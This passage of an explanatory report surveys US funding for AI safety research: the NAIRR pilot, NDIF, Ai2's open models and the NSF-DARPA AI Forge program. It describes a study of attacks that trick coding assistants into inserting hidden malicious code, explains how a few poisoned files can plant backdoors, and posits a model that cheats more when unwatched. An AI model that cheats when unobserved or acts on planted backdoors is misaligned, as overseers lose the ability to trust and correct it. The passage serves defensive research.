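- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias;
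- making models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy;
- making models less vulnerable to attack;
- getting better at assuring that models fit society's values and obey safety guarantees.

The last aim covers a good deal of alignment research. Projects on other subjects, such as health care, could also get computing time, but they had lower priority.

In May 2024 NSF and the Department of Energy chose 35 projects for the National AI Research Resource pilot. Of these, 27 were assigned to NSF-funded machines, such as Delta at the University of Illinois, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. The other eight were assigned to the department's own machines. The call for projects put safety first but also supported plenty of other work. The subjects ranged from the safety of language models to aquatic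 science and farm pests, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. At Drexel University, researchers planned to give language models an internal control center inspired by the human prefrontal cortex, according to Drexel Magazine. The three projects in Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects* were mostly about using AI in science.

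### Two safety projects and their findings

Srikumar's project at the University of Utah received 20,000 hours on Delta to study compression, which shrinks a language model so it can run on a cheaper device such as a phone. Compression usually reduces accuracy slightly. Developers check for that, but they are less likely to check whether the smaller model has become more biased.

*Beyond Perplexity* (2024), which probably came out of this work, tested compressed models for several kinds of harm. Compression sometimes made a model less likely to produce toxic text, but it could still worsen the model's portrayal of social groups. Stronger compression also affected groups unequally, which an average can hide. Suppose a model makes mistakes for 10% of its 1,000 users. After compression, the rate falls to 9% among the 900 users who write in the most common dialect and rises to 19% among the 100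 who write in another. The total is still 100 mistakes (81 + 19). The paper recommends measuring each group and dialect separately, which takes a developer little extra work.

In the second project, a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built a tool called MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could subtly manipulate AI coding assistants into adding hidden malicious code to results that look normal. For example, an assistant might write a login page that works perfectly but also sends every password to a stranger. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reported that the team had uncovered a new risk, attacks on the AI system itself instead of on the software it produces. The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning had already been studying such attacks since 2018, but coding assistants make them more urgent. NSF gave no success rate, so it is hard to judge from its summary how easy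 the attack is.

### Who contributes

NSF leads the pilot with 13 other federal agencies and, by its own count, 28 private contributors. Most of the available GPUs are in university supercomputing centers. OpenAI and Anthropic offer the use of their models, and other companies offer cloud computing, specialized chips or software.

Company contributions can stop, and by January 2026 the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google were on pause, according to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026). The federally supported machines it lists had 1,360 GPUs of NVIDIA's H100 generation. Running day and night, these would supply about 12 million GPU-hours a year, shared with the machines' other users. Researchers had asked for nearly 100 million GPU-hours by the end of the pilot's first year, according to *One Year In*, by OpenMined, one of the pilot's nonprofit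 partners.

### How to apply

Everyone on the team has to work through an eligible organization in the United States, but most resources do not require citizenship. The project must include an AI component. Research projects have two main routes.

| | Start-up project | Research project |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Online form, plus an optional page | Up to three pages |
| Resources | One | One or more |
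| Time to use them | Up to 3 months | Up to 12 months |
| Decision | Within 2 weeks | Within 3 months |

Reviewers look at research requests about once a month, so it makes sense to apply by the 15th. At least two of them read each request. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful projects to machines and may give a team less than it asked for or something different. Getting started on the machine takes another one to three weeks. Even so, the whole process is faster than the six months NSF aims for with an ordinary grant.

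Requests to the NAIRR Pilot seem much more likely to succeed than NSF proposals. By spring 2025 the pilot had received more than 600 requests and had 350 approved projects under way, so over half may have succeeded, compared with 19% of NSF proposals that year. The comparison is rough because some requests were probably still waiting for a decision.

The committee's membership matters to anyone who studies a company's weaknesses. A team can ask the pilot to hide its request from the private partners if it asks only for government-funded machines, but not if it wants free use of a company's model. The pilot publishes the title and abstract of every project it supports.

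Teams must also make their research products openly available. Before applying, a team that expects to find dangerous jailbreaks should agree with the pilot's staff on what it may withhold.

### What the reviewers want

Reviewers consider whether a project fits the pilot's focus areas, is feasible and ready to start, needs the resources, has a capable team, and justifies the amount it requests. They don't score Intellectual Merit or Broader Impacts, but they do want evidence that the science is sound. This should help useful work that ordinary merit review undervalues, such as testing an existing monitor on twenty newer agents. A team proposing that could easily show that it is ready and knows how much computing it needs.

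In exploratory work, by contrast, a researcher searching a model's internals for signs of hidden aims may not know how many experiments the search will take. A start-up project is a good way to find out.

Most of the advice for applicants is about arithmetic. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, criticized a request for 18,000 hours on four-GPU machines, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicants justified it with past experiments that had used about 1,000 or 2,000 GPU-hours, but never explained how they got from one figure to the other.

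In a request they considered excellent, the team planned 200 training runs and had measured one run at about 500 GPU-hours. It wanted to split the work between two machines. If each takes half the runs, the first needs

100 runs × 500 GPU-hours = 50,000 GPU-hours,

which is what the team requested. Another of their excellent examples has a mistake in it. The applicants wanted 50 million input tokens a month at $5 per million and 75 million output tokens at $15 per million (a token is a short piece of text). They put the monthly cost at $1,335, but it comes to $250 + $1,125 = $1,375. Reviewers evidently forgive a small slip if they can follow the steps.

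### NAIRR Secure

Some safety research requires data that a team can't put on an ordinary shared machine. For example, a hospital's model might reveal details of the patients whose records it was trained on, and testing for that requires the records. NSF set up NAIRR Secure, led by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, for research that needs privacy and security protections. The pilot's resources now include a secure enclave for the statistical analysis of federal data.

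NAIRR Secure is mainly for protecting sensitive data. A team measuring a model's knowledge of how to make weapons needs to protect the model's output instead, so NAIRR Secure may not take the project.

### How much goes to safety now

Safety has become a smaller part of the pilot's stated purpose. All five aims of the first call concerned safety. Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* gives a later list of five subject areas, including cancer treatment, farming, and a single area for AI safety, reliability, security and privacy. By September 2025, the pilot had six focus areas, and safety was only part of one, which combined AI for scientific discovery with "interpretability, security and trust".

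NSF publishes no breakdown of the pilot's projects by purpose, so the share that is safety work has to be estimated. The pilot featured 12 projects on its homepage in May 2026, reproduced in NAIRR Pilot's *Current Opportunities*, and NSF highlighted five in its two-year review. One project, on planning cancer treatment, is in both, which leaves 16. Two of these count as safety work because their title or summary is mainly about the security, interpretability or trustworthiness of AI itself: the Louisiana study of coding assistants and the National Deep Inference Fabric, described below. The estimated share is therefore about one in eight.

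This estimate is weak. Even with a random sample of 16, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 38%, and this sample isn't random, because publicists chose the projects for their appeal. The homepage's selection also changes. In March 2026 it included the Louisiana project and one on backdoors in large models, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki's *NSF National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, but both were gone by May. Classifying the abstracts in the pilot's public list of awards and weighting each project by its computing time could produce a much better figure in a few days.

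If about one in eight of the pilot's more than 800 projects is about safety, it has supported roughly 100 safety projects. That would be about five times as many as Safe Learning-Enabled Systems has supported, although computing time doesn't cover researchers' salaries.

### NAIRR at the end of 2026

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making NAIRR permanent (Government Executive, 2026). On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced a $35 million award over five years to run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. NAIRR has served about 900 research teams and educators so far (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). Improving "AI interpretability, security and trust" is one of its four goals.

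The $7 million a year is for coordination, a national portal, training and user support. The computers have to come from other awards and from partners. Neither NSF nor the San Diego center announced a total budget for NAIRR or cited a law that guarantees one, so NAIRR's funding probably depends on what NSF can spare each year. For comparison, the NSF office responsible for shared computing spent $249 million on all its programs in fiscal year 2025, according to an NSF presentation (2026).

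*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a paper on unequal access to research, notes that NSF's current award for ACCESS ends in 2027. ACCESS is an older program that allocates time on many of the same machines. The operations center is still working out how the permanent resource will operate. A PI who needs computing time for a three-year project should therefore have a fallback for the later years.

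### State and regional hubs

In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million program to fund state and regional AI infrastructure hubs. The agency expects to make about ten awards, typically of $4 million to $12 million over five years, and no more than one per state or region. The first proposals were due on November 4, 2026, and the next are due on November 3, 2027.

Under *State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), NSF does not pay for hardware, software or cloud services. A group of universities has to raise that money from its state, companies or donors, and NSF then pays for technical staff, training and coordination. This favors states that already have a large computer for their universities. States with no computing resources may find it hard to qualify, though NSF also offers planning grants.

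The program aims to widen access to computing, speed up scientific discovery and train a workforce. Safety is not one of its goals, but safety researchers can still benefit because a GPU works as well for interpretability as for chemistry. Each hub will decide how to allocate its machines, and an institution can take part in only one proposal, so a PI should find out which group the university has joined and ask for allocation rules that leave room for research on AI itself.

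### Looking inside large models remotely

A very large model is hard to study even when researchers have computing time. Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, so a team needs at least 11 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load the model. If 50 groups each load their own copy, they tie up 550 GPUs, many of which sit idle when the researchers aren't running experiments.

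The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared service that hosts large open models and lets researchers inspect and change the models' internal calculations over the internet. NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to build it, and it runs in partnership with the Delta computing cluster. The service is free, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Wallace and Bau, 2024) describes how NDIF works. A researcher writes an experiment on a laptop with NNsight, an extension of a common programming library for neural networks. NNsight first records the steps as a graph that shows which internal values to read or replace, and at what point in the calculation. NDIF then runs the model with those changes and returns the results.

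Suppose a researcher suspects that a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. The researcher writes two versions of a task that differ only in whether a person will read the log. The model cheats 5% of the time in the watched version and 40% in the unwatched one. The researcher then runs the unwatched version again, but replaces the model's internal state at one layer with the state recorded in the watched version. If cheating falls to 8%, the replacement has removed

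(40 − 8) / (40 − 5) = 32/35 ≈ 91%

of the difference. The state at that layer must carry most of the information that changes the model's behavior. If cheating stays at 40%, the researcher tries another layer. Nobody can do this through an ordinary chatbot, which offers no way to replace the internal state.

A successful replacement doesn't prove that the model has a concept of being watched. The replaced state may also contain other information, such as the prompt's tone, so the researcher would need to repeat the test with many differently worded prompts.

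The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) works only with models whose weights are open. The largest model listed on its page *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama-3.1-405B, released in July 2024. Findings from it may not hold for the strongest current models, whose developers keep the weights private. Credits for those models, like the ones AI Forge offers, pay for prompts and responses but do not by themselves give researchers access to the internals.

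### Fully open models from Ai2

Researchers can learn little from a model's weights about how training shaped its behavior. If a model flatters its users, for example, a researcher with only the weights may find where the tendency is stored but can't tell which training examples caused it. A researcher who also has the training data and methods can look for examples of flattery, remove them, retrain a small version of the model and see whether the tendency disappears.

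NSF is funding AI models whose internals researchers can study. According to NSF, it awarded $75 million, and NVIDIA added $77 million, for a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit. Ai2 says in *NSF OMAI* that it will build a fully open set of models for scientists, starting from its existing Olmo and Molmo models. The project began using new NVIDIA machines in 2026. Ai2 argues that without the weights, data and methods, researchers are "left studying a black box".

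NSF's share alone is almost four times what it and its partners planned to spend on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The purpose is scientific discovery, so the benefit to safety researchers is a side effect, though it may be a large one. Many questions about where unwanted behavior comes from are practically impossible to answer without the training data. Openness also creates a risk that grows with the model's abilities, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. For now, that risk is probably small compared with the benefit, since developers already release the weights of other capable models without the data that would help researchers study them.

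### What a typical allocation can do

NYU Tandon announced that the pilot gave one New York University researcher 50,000 GPU-hours on Delta in the first round. At $2 an hour, that time is worth $100,000, or $155,000 if the university would have charged 55% overhead on it. The same money would pay for one student for 1.7 years.

A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations for a model with *N* parameters that processes *T* tokens:

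running the model: 2 × *N* × *T*

training the model: 6 × *N* × *T*

An A100, a GPU widely used in university centers, can do at most 312 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that rate, it would do about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations in an hour.

For the interpretability study, assume that a team takes 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens and makes 3,200 different replacements in each. This means 3.2 million runs and 1.6 billion tokens. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the study takes

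2 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or about 57 GPU-hours. For the fine-tuning study, assume that a team plants a different hidden aim in each of 40 copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, training each copy on 100 million tokens. Companies seldom publish the size of a frontier training run, so the figure of 5 × 10²⁵ operations is also an assumption.

| Work | GPU-hours | Compared with 50,000 |
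|---|---|---|
| Interpretability study, 8 billion parameters | 57 | 0.1% |
| Same study, 405 billion parameters | 2,900 | 6% |
| Fine-tuning study, 40 copies | 3,700 | 7% |
| Hubble, a set of models for studying memorization | 200,000 | 4 times |
| Frontier training run | 111 million | 2,200 times |

The Hubble figure is the actual use reported in *Hubble* (2025). The calculated figures for the first three studies are optimistic, because real experiments fail and small jobs use GPUs inefficiently. Even if each study took ten times as long, it would still fit into one allocation. So for much interpretability and fine-tuning research, the main limit is which models' internals a team can access.

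None of the routes described here provides enough computing power to train a frontier model. Training one on all 400 of Delta's A100 GPUs would take about 32 years. University researchers can train a goal into a finished model, but they can't observe a goal developing while a leading company trains its newest model unless the company lets them.

Projects the size of Hubble depend most on the future of NAIRR. The Hubble team trained language models to study how they memorize copyrighted or personal text, which took the equivalent of 130 days on 64 GPUs. The GPUs came from NVIDIA's cloud service, one of those on pause in January 2026, so a team planning a similar project now may have to compete for time on a university supercomputer.

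## AI Forge: the joint program with DARPA on interpretability, control and robustness

On June 1, 2026, NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched AI Forge, which funds one-year university projects on understanding, controlling and securing AI systems. It is the current NSF program closest in subject to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but teams pitch their ideas to a council instead of sending full proposals to outside experts. Funded teams also get free use of leading AI companies' models.

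### Where the program came from

The idea for AI Forge comes from one line in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The administration wanted DARPA to lead a program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI systems for the government. CAISI has since changed its name, and its NIST web page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

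In January 2026, eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies met at a workshop to agree on the problems that most needed research. The resulting DARPA report, *AI Forge*, describes 15 of these problems and is the main guide for applicants. DARPA's account of the workshop mentions no universities, although universities are supposed to lead all the research.

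DARPA argues that companies neglect these problems because solving them brings no quick profit. That is plausible for some of them, such as keeping a group of AI agents useful after an enemy has taken over a few, but less so for others. Companies already have reasons to study attackers who adapt, for example, because they lose customers if strangers can manipulate their agents.

Marge (2026), who manages AI Forge at DARPA, names DARPA as the program's lead and NSF as co-lead in *Frontier AI for National Security*. Erwin Gianchandani, head of the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships, spoke for NSF at the launch, so that directorate is probably a better place to send questions than CISE. Neither agency announced a budget or said how they would split the cost.

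### The 15 challenges

DARPA sorted the challenges into three "thrusts" of five each. The table paraphrases the challenges in two of them.

| Interpretability | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|
| Find the internal mechanisms that cause a model's decisions, and use them to predict its behavior | Limit the damage from poisoned training data |
| Trace failures that appear only after many steps, without access to the model's internals | Defend against attackers, including AI systems, who probe and adapt |
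| Generate explanations automatically and check that they are true | Keep groups of AI agents working when an attacker controls some of them |
| Explain the plans, memory and tool use of AI agents | Protect models that keep learning while in use |
| Evaluate AI systems that do science beyond human expertise | Measure robustness well enough to support decisions about deployment |

The third thrust, AI control, aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend and to lay the groundwork for meaningful human control over more capable future systems.

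The second interpretability challenge is to trace a failure back to its cause. It suits teams that can use a company's model but can't see inside it. Suppose an AI agent manages spare parts for a fleet of aircraft and orders the wrong engine part at step 200 of a task. The mistake might go back to step 51, when the agent read an outdated catalog and copied a wrong part number into its notes.

If the team has saved the agent's notes, messages and files after every step, it can restart the agent from any point and count how often the failure recurs. If the agent orders the wrong part in 4% of runs that start just before step 51 and in 70% of runs that start just after it, something in that step raised the risk by 66 percentage points. The team can then correct the part number in the notes and restart the agent. If the rate falls back to 4%, the wrong number was the cause.

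Testing all 200 points with 50 runs each would take 10,000 runs. By starting in the middle and halving the range each time, the team can find the step by testing about eight points, or 400 runs. This works only if the risk jumps at a single step. If it rises by a third of a percentage point at each of the 200 steps, there is no single step to find. DARPA wants methods that can handle this gradual drift too. The team also has to recreate the outside world as it was, which is hard if a supplier has since changed its website. DARPA therefore wants tools that monitor agents continuously and keep verifiable records.

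**Training on poisoned data.** DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee that an internet-sized training set is clean. An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor (harmful behavior that a particular signal triggers) with the same small number of files, however large the dataset is. If 250 files are enough, they make up 0.025% of a million files but only 0.000025% of a billion, so adding clean data makes the bad files harder to find without weakening the attack.

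DARPA is therefore looking for ways to limit how much any part of the data can influence a model. One existing method, for classifiers, uses a fixed rule to divide the training files into *k* groups, trains a separate model on each group and lets the models vote. A bad file can corrupt only the model that trained on its group. If all *k* models agree on an answer, then *r* poisoned files can't have changed the result as long as

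*k* − *r* > *r*, or *r* < *k*/2.

With 101 models in agreement, the answer is safe against up to 50 poisoned files. To protect against 250, a developer would need at least 501 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the data. A spam filter might still work with so little data per model, but a language model would be far weaker. A project could look for a less demanding guarantee, perhaps one that covers only the last stage of training, where there is much less data. It could also develop tests that reveal a backdoor's effects when nobody can find the files that caused it. In either case, DARPA expects the team to state what kind of attacker it assumes.

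### How a university applies

A university first has to join the AI Forge forum. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that runs the forum, posts each call to the members. *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that operates the application website, sets out the steps and the rules of the first cycle.

Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. If it submits more, only the first one that meets the rules counts. A PI can submit directly with a letter of endorsement from the university's administration, so if the university doesn't coordinate its teams, the first to get a letter could take the only slot.

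Universities have had some practice at this, because DARPA also accepted only one response per university to *AI Forge Program* (2026), its request for information about their abilities and interests. The University of Colorado's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026) gave faculty until June 16 to describe their achievements in up to 250 words, and a campus team then combined the material for the June 22 deadline. Combining material works for a list of strengths, but an abstract about one challenge can't include everyone.

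The abstract can be up to five pages long, not counting the CVs, the estimate of staff and costs, the references and the forms. Riverside Research passes the submissions to the AI Forge Governing Council, which invites some teams to Pitch Day. The PI or a co-PI has to present, preferably in person, and the university normally pays for the trip. The council then makes the final selection.

Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning team for a 12-month project, which DARPA calls a Project Venture. The team demonstrates its results to the council. The work must qualify as fundamental research, which normally means that it is unclassified and the team can publish it.

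A subcontract under a defense program involves different paperwork from an NSF grant. For example, the university has to meet basic federal rules for protecting contract information. In June, DARPA asked universities whether they had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of selection and, if not, what usually delayed them. It makes sense for a PI to talk to the university's contracts office before writing the abstract.

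### Who can take part, and on what terms

Only US citizens and permanent residents can be PIs or co-PIs. In June, DARPA expected this limit to cover all key researchers, but the first cycle's rules allow a researcher on an H-1B work visa, for example, to be a technical lead. Every participant who is not a citizen, including permanent residents, must submit a justification, a form and two identity documents, and DARPA must approve them before the pitch phase. A PI whose PhD students mostly come from abroad has to allow time for this.

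The PI must spend at least 20% of their working time on the project throughout the year, which comes to about 2.4 months of work. Co-PIs have no minimum, though reviewers consider whether the team has promised enough time to succeed.

GovSignals lists only US universities and military academies as eligible to lead. Companies and other outside partners can join as subcontractors or consultants if Riverside Research approves. National laboratories and the government's other dedicated research centers cannot take part. A nonprofit AI safety group would therefore need a university to lead its proposal, and that proposal would have to be the university's only entry.

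The organizers expect teams to release their results under a permissive open-source license. They encourage Apache 2.0, and the government has to approve any alternative. NSF's fairness program with Amazon had a similar rule. Teams must also disclose any existing intellectual property they plan to use, even code they have already released.

Computing comes on top of the budget, as credits for cloud services and companies' models. Applicants estimate what they need, and there is no fixed limit per project. Suppose each of the 400 runs in the spare-parts example uses two million tokens, at an assumed price of $10 per million. Tracing that one failure would cost

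400 × 2 × $10 = $8,000,

and a study of 100 such failures would cost $800,000. Few university teams could pay for that out of an ordinary grant.

### How much money a team can get

DARPA's request for information mentioned projects of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher", but the first cycle capped them at $1.5 million, including overhead. DARPA has not explained the difference. The request was a planning document that offered no money, so the calls for later cycles may allow larger awards. DARPA may also have included computing credits in its range, since a $1.5 million project with $800,000 in credits is worth $2.3 million.

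Even $1.5 million is a lot for one year. The largest Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants paid the same amount over as many as four years, and NSF's median research grant pays about a tenth as much per year. Under the assumptions of the earlier example budget, the PI's 2.4 months and $15,000 for travel and small purchases would cost $97,650 with overhead. The rest would pay for

$1,402,350 / $89,750 ≈ 15.6 student-years.

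Hardly any professor has 15 students free for a single year. A team would more likely hire postdocs, who become productive sooner, or split the money among several co-PIs who already have people working on the problem. The cap therefore favors large, established groups, even though a small group could ask for less.

### What has happened since August 2026

DARPA says the request for information drew nearly 130 responses. In late August, the forum listed 129 institutions, including MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon but not Stanford or Princeton. GovSignals reports that the first cycle has closed.

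DARPA and NSF do not seem to have announced any awards by early December. They may have chosen the winners without publicity, or Riverside Research may still be negotiating subcontracts. The first call for abstracts followed the request for information, which closed on June 22. Less than six months have passed since then, so AI Forge could still be faster than NSF's six-month goal for an ordinary proposal.

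The organizers have already changed the research agenda for the second cycle. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth thrust, AI assurance. The new thrust partly reorganizes existing work, since one of its two challenges, verifying the scientific results of AI systems that exceed human expertise, was part of interpretability in the first cycle. The other challenge is to keep justifying trust in a system as conditions change.

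Interpretability now has two challenges, predicting failures early and establishing their causes. The spare-parts project would still fit the second. Robustness also has two, resisting attackers who adapt and recovering after an attack. Measuring robustness is no longer a separate challenge, nor is protecting models that keep learning. Unsuccessful teams can submit a revised idea in a later cycle only if it fits that cycle's challenges, so a team that proposed a new robustness benchmark in the first cycle may have to make it part of a project on defense.

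GovSignals promised a schedule for October 23. The organizers expect to issue calls about every six months. The first came in the summer of 2026, so the second is probably due this winter. The phrase "6-month venture cycles" in Marge's slides probably refers to the interval between calls, since the projects last 12 months.

### AI Forge and merit review compared

| | AI Forge | Ordinary NSF merit review |
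|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A council under DARPA and NSF | NSF staff, with advice from outside experts |
| What applicants prepare | Five-page abstract, then a pitch | Full proposal, usually with a 15-page description |
| Speed | A call about every six months; time to award not yet known | Answer within six months, as a goal |
| Length of award | 12 months | Three years on average |
| Who sets the question | Agencies and AI companies | The PI, within the program's field |
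| Who is shut out | All but one team per university; PIs and co-PIs who are neither citizens nor permanent residents; nonprofits and companies as leaders | Depends on the program; Future CoRe has no restrictions on who can be PI |

The organizers put the evaluation criteria in the notice to forum members, so a researcher whose university has not joined may be unable to check how the council judges abstracts. NSF publishes its criteria and sends every applicant the reviews. In AI Forge, Riverside Research notifies the losing teams, but the published steps do not entitle them to an explanation.

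AI companies also have a larger role in AI Forge than Amazon had in the fairness program, where NSF kept it away from the proposals. They helped define the AI Forge challenges and will have their own advisory board. Marge seems to list project selection among that board's contributions, although the council approves the projects. DARPA told universities that it would share their responses to the June request with companies that join the forum.

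### The case for AI Forge

Speed matters more for research on language models than for most science. A team that applied to NSF's Expeditions program in December 2026 would start work around July 2028. An AI Forge team could finish its project before then, while people still use the models it studied. The AI Forge application is also short, so a team loses less time if it is rejected.

Access to models may matter even more. Marge says companies have the computing power but a narrow focus, while universities have broad interests but little computing power. Credits would let a university test its methods on the strongest models available. They help most with research on a model's behavior, such as tracing failures without access to its internals. A team working on the first interpretability challenge needs a model's weights, so it may have to use open-weight models unless a company agrees to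 give it more access.

In NSF's general computing programs, safety researchers have to convince reviewers that answering a safety question would contribute to knowledge. AI Forge also removes this obstacle, because its organizers have already decided which questions matter and a team only has to show that it can make progress on one of them. This is a large advantage for researchers whose questions are on the program's list, such as why AI agents fail, but it doesn't help those with other questions.

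### The case against it

DARPA frames the research around national security, which settles some questions before the work starts. In the challenge on models that keep learning while in use, DARPA holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks. A researcher could propose a way to protect such a model, but would have trouble proposing to study whether the military should use one at all. Benkler made a similar objection to Amazon's fairness program. The agencies also hope that the research will speed up the adoption of AI. That is a reasonable aim when researchers are building a defense, but it is a poor fit for a study that might find a system unsafe.

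Some researchers can adapt their work to the program. A team that studies why chatbots flatter their users could propose to study assistants that tell intelligence analysts what they want to hear, and most of the science would be the same. Work on how chatbots affect people with depression would be much harder to adapt. Some academics also refuse military money on principle, so the program loses their ideas even when those ideas would fit.

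A team that wants to show that a company's safeguards fail would depend on credits from the forum, and perhaps from that same company. The organizers could reduce the pressure this creates by guaranteeing the credits for the full 12 months, whatever the team finds.

One year is also short. It is enough to test a method or build a prototype, but a PhD student needs funding for several more years, and some questions about how models change over time take longer to answer. The final demonstration favors results that a team can show working. It would not have suited the proof that nobody can build a strong watermark, which was one of the more useful results from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

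The limit of one entry per university may do the most damage. Suppose 65 of the 129 institutions submit an abstract and the council makes four awards, in line with the "several" a year that DARPA expected. The success rate would be about 6%, compared with 19% for NSF proposals in fiscal year 2025. If each abstract first had to beat two others on its own campus, an average team's chance would be about 2%. Universities with many AI researchers would have to hold back the most good ideas, and their administrators, who may know little about AI safety, would choose which one to submit.

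Researchers can get around the limit by joining another university's team as a co-PI or subcontractor, which does not count as an entry for their own university. A co-PI can be on any number of abstracts. A PI who loses their own university's competition could look for a partner at a university that has joined the forum but has few people working on the same challenge.

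## Keeping an award: reports, changed priorities and terminations

A researcher with an NSF grant has to report on it every year and get approval for major changes. Since April 2025, grantees have also had to consider that NSF might end a grant early because its subject no longer fits the agency's priorities or because the government is in a dispute with their university.

### What a grantee owes

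The PI sends the program officer an annual report, normally at least 90 days before the end of each budget year. On a continuing grant, NSF holds back the next year's money until it has approved the report. Within 120 days after the award ends, the PI submits a final report and a separate outcomes report for the public. An overdue report can delay other proposals from the PI and the co-PIs.

A team can change its methods as results come in, but it needs NSF's approval to change the project's objectives. The university also needs approval if the PI will be away from the project for more than three months or will cut the time they promised to it by a quarter or more. A team that needs more time but no more money can ask for a no-cost extension.

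### When the PI leaves

The award belongs to the university, so a PI who moves to another university can't simply take it along. The two universities can ask NSF to transfer what is left of the award, or the old university can keep it and propose a new PI.

A principal investigator's move to an AI company is harder to accommodate. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems did not accept applications from companies, so an award from that program would almost certainly have to stay at the university. The university would ask NSF to approve a new principal investigator, most likely a co-PI. If it had nobody suitable, the project might end early, and the PhD students would lose their funding as well as their supervisor.

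*Curriculum Vitae* (Barak, 2025) lists Sitan Chen and Sham Kakade as co-PIs on the award for Harvard's generative AI project, which implies that Barak led it. Barak joined OpenAI's technical staff in January 2024, three months after NSF announced the award, but remained a Harvard professor. Barak's biography still lists both positions, so the award did not need to move. It is unclear whether Barak's hours on the project fell enough to require approval, or whether a co-PI took over.

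A researcher who works for both a university and a leading AI company gives the university team a close view of how the company works, but also has a conflict of interest. NSF described the Harvard project as building fail-safes for "generative AI technologies like ChatGPT", an OpenAI product. A university would normally have to manage that conflict, for example by having a co-PI without ties to the company supervise any tests of its models.

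### What NSF changed in April 2025

On April 18, 2025, NSF's then director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, issued a new statement of priorities (*Updates on Priorities*, 2025). Reviewers would still apply the Intellectual Merit and Broader Impacts criteria. But efforts to bring more people into science now had to be open to all Americans, and research with a narrow impact on groups defined by protected characteristics, such as race or sex, no longer fit the priorities. NSF also stopped supporting research that aimed to combat "misinformation" and could be used to infringe Americans' free speech.

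Researchers could still study a particular group if the scientific question required it. NSF gave the example of technology to assist people with disabilities. AI remained one of the administration's priorities, so the change did not threaten AI safety as a subject.

NSF applied the statement to pending proposals and existing awards as well as new ones. It returned some proposals "without review" even though outside experts had already reviewed them. It ended existing awards under the "Termination and Enforcement" clause of its general grant conditions, according to the University of Minnesota's *NSF Award Terminations and Statement of Priorities*. NSF told grantees that their awards no longer served its program goals or priorities. Because it did not accuse them of breaking any rules, it reasoned that they had nothing to dispute and refused to consider appeals. A PI who met every requirement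 of a grant could therefore still lose it, and could challenge the decision only in court.

After NSF terminates a grant, the grantee has 30 days to claim costs from before the termination date. Suppose a team has spent $300,000 of an $800,000 grant, and its university has claimed $240,000 of that from NSF. The university can still recover the other $60,000 if it documents the spending in time, but NSF allows no corrections after the final payment. The team loses the remaining $500,000, which would have paid for about 5.6 student-years in the earlier example budget.

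NSF gave conflicting answers about which reports these grantees still had to write. In one answer, it waived all of them except a summary of progress with the costs. In another, it waived only the public outcomes report and still expected a final or annual report within 120 days. A PI should ask NSF for a written answer, since a missing report could hold up later proposals.

### How many AI awards NSF ended

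By May 21, 2025, NSF had terminated 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. That total includes money the grantees had already spent. STEM education accounted for 839 of the grants. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) adds that nearly 300 were in the social and behavioral sciences, which leaves about 600 for all other fields, including computing. Nearly 200 of the 1,752 were Harvard grants, which NSF terminated regardless of subject.

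There seems to be no published count of the terminated awards for AI safety, fairness and trustworthiness, or of their value. NSF ended some fairness grants in 2025, but the available summaries sort terminations by directorate or program, and AI safety is neither. Someone could count these awards by reading the abstracts of the computing awards in Grant Witness, a public database of disrupted grants, but they would have to decide, for example, whether a project on teaching people how AI works counts as trustworthiness research.

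The totals also depend on the date. Grant Witness listed 1,552 canceled NSF grants on August 29, 2025, according to Physics Today's *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations*. That was fewer than NSF's own list had in May, probably because courts had restored some grants by August. In June 2026, *NSF grant data update* (Scott, 2026) put the unspent money in NSF grants that were still terminated at $762 million, again for all subjects.

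Ross (2026) noted in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* that NSF had not updated its own list since June 2025. Suspensions don't appear in public grant records, so Grant Witness depends on researchers to report them.

### The Harvard and UCLA safety awards

The administration penalized both Harvard and UCLA, which had Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards on generative AI.

In April 2025, Harvard refused the government's demands to change its governance and policies. In May, agencies sent grant termination letters to its researchers. If the safety award was still active, it was very probably terminated too, though no public account of the dispute seems to mention it by name.

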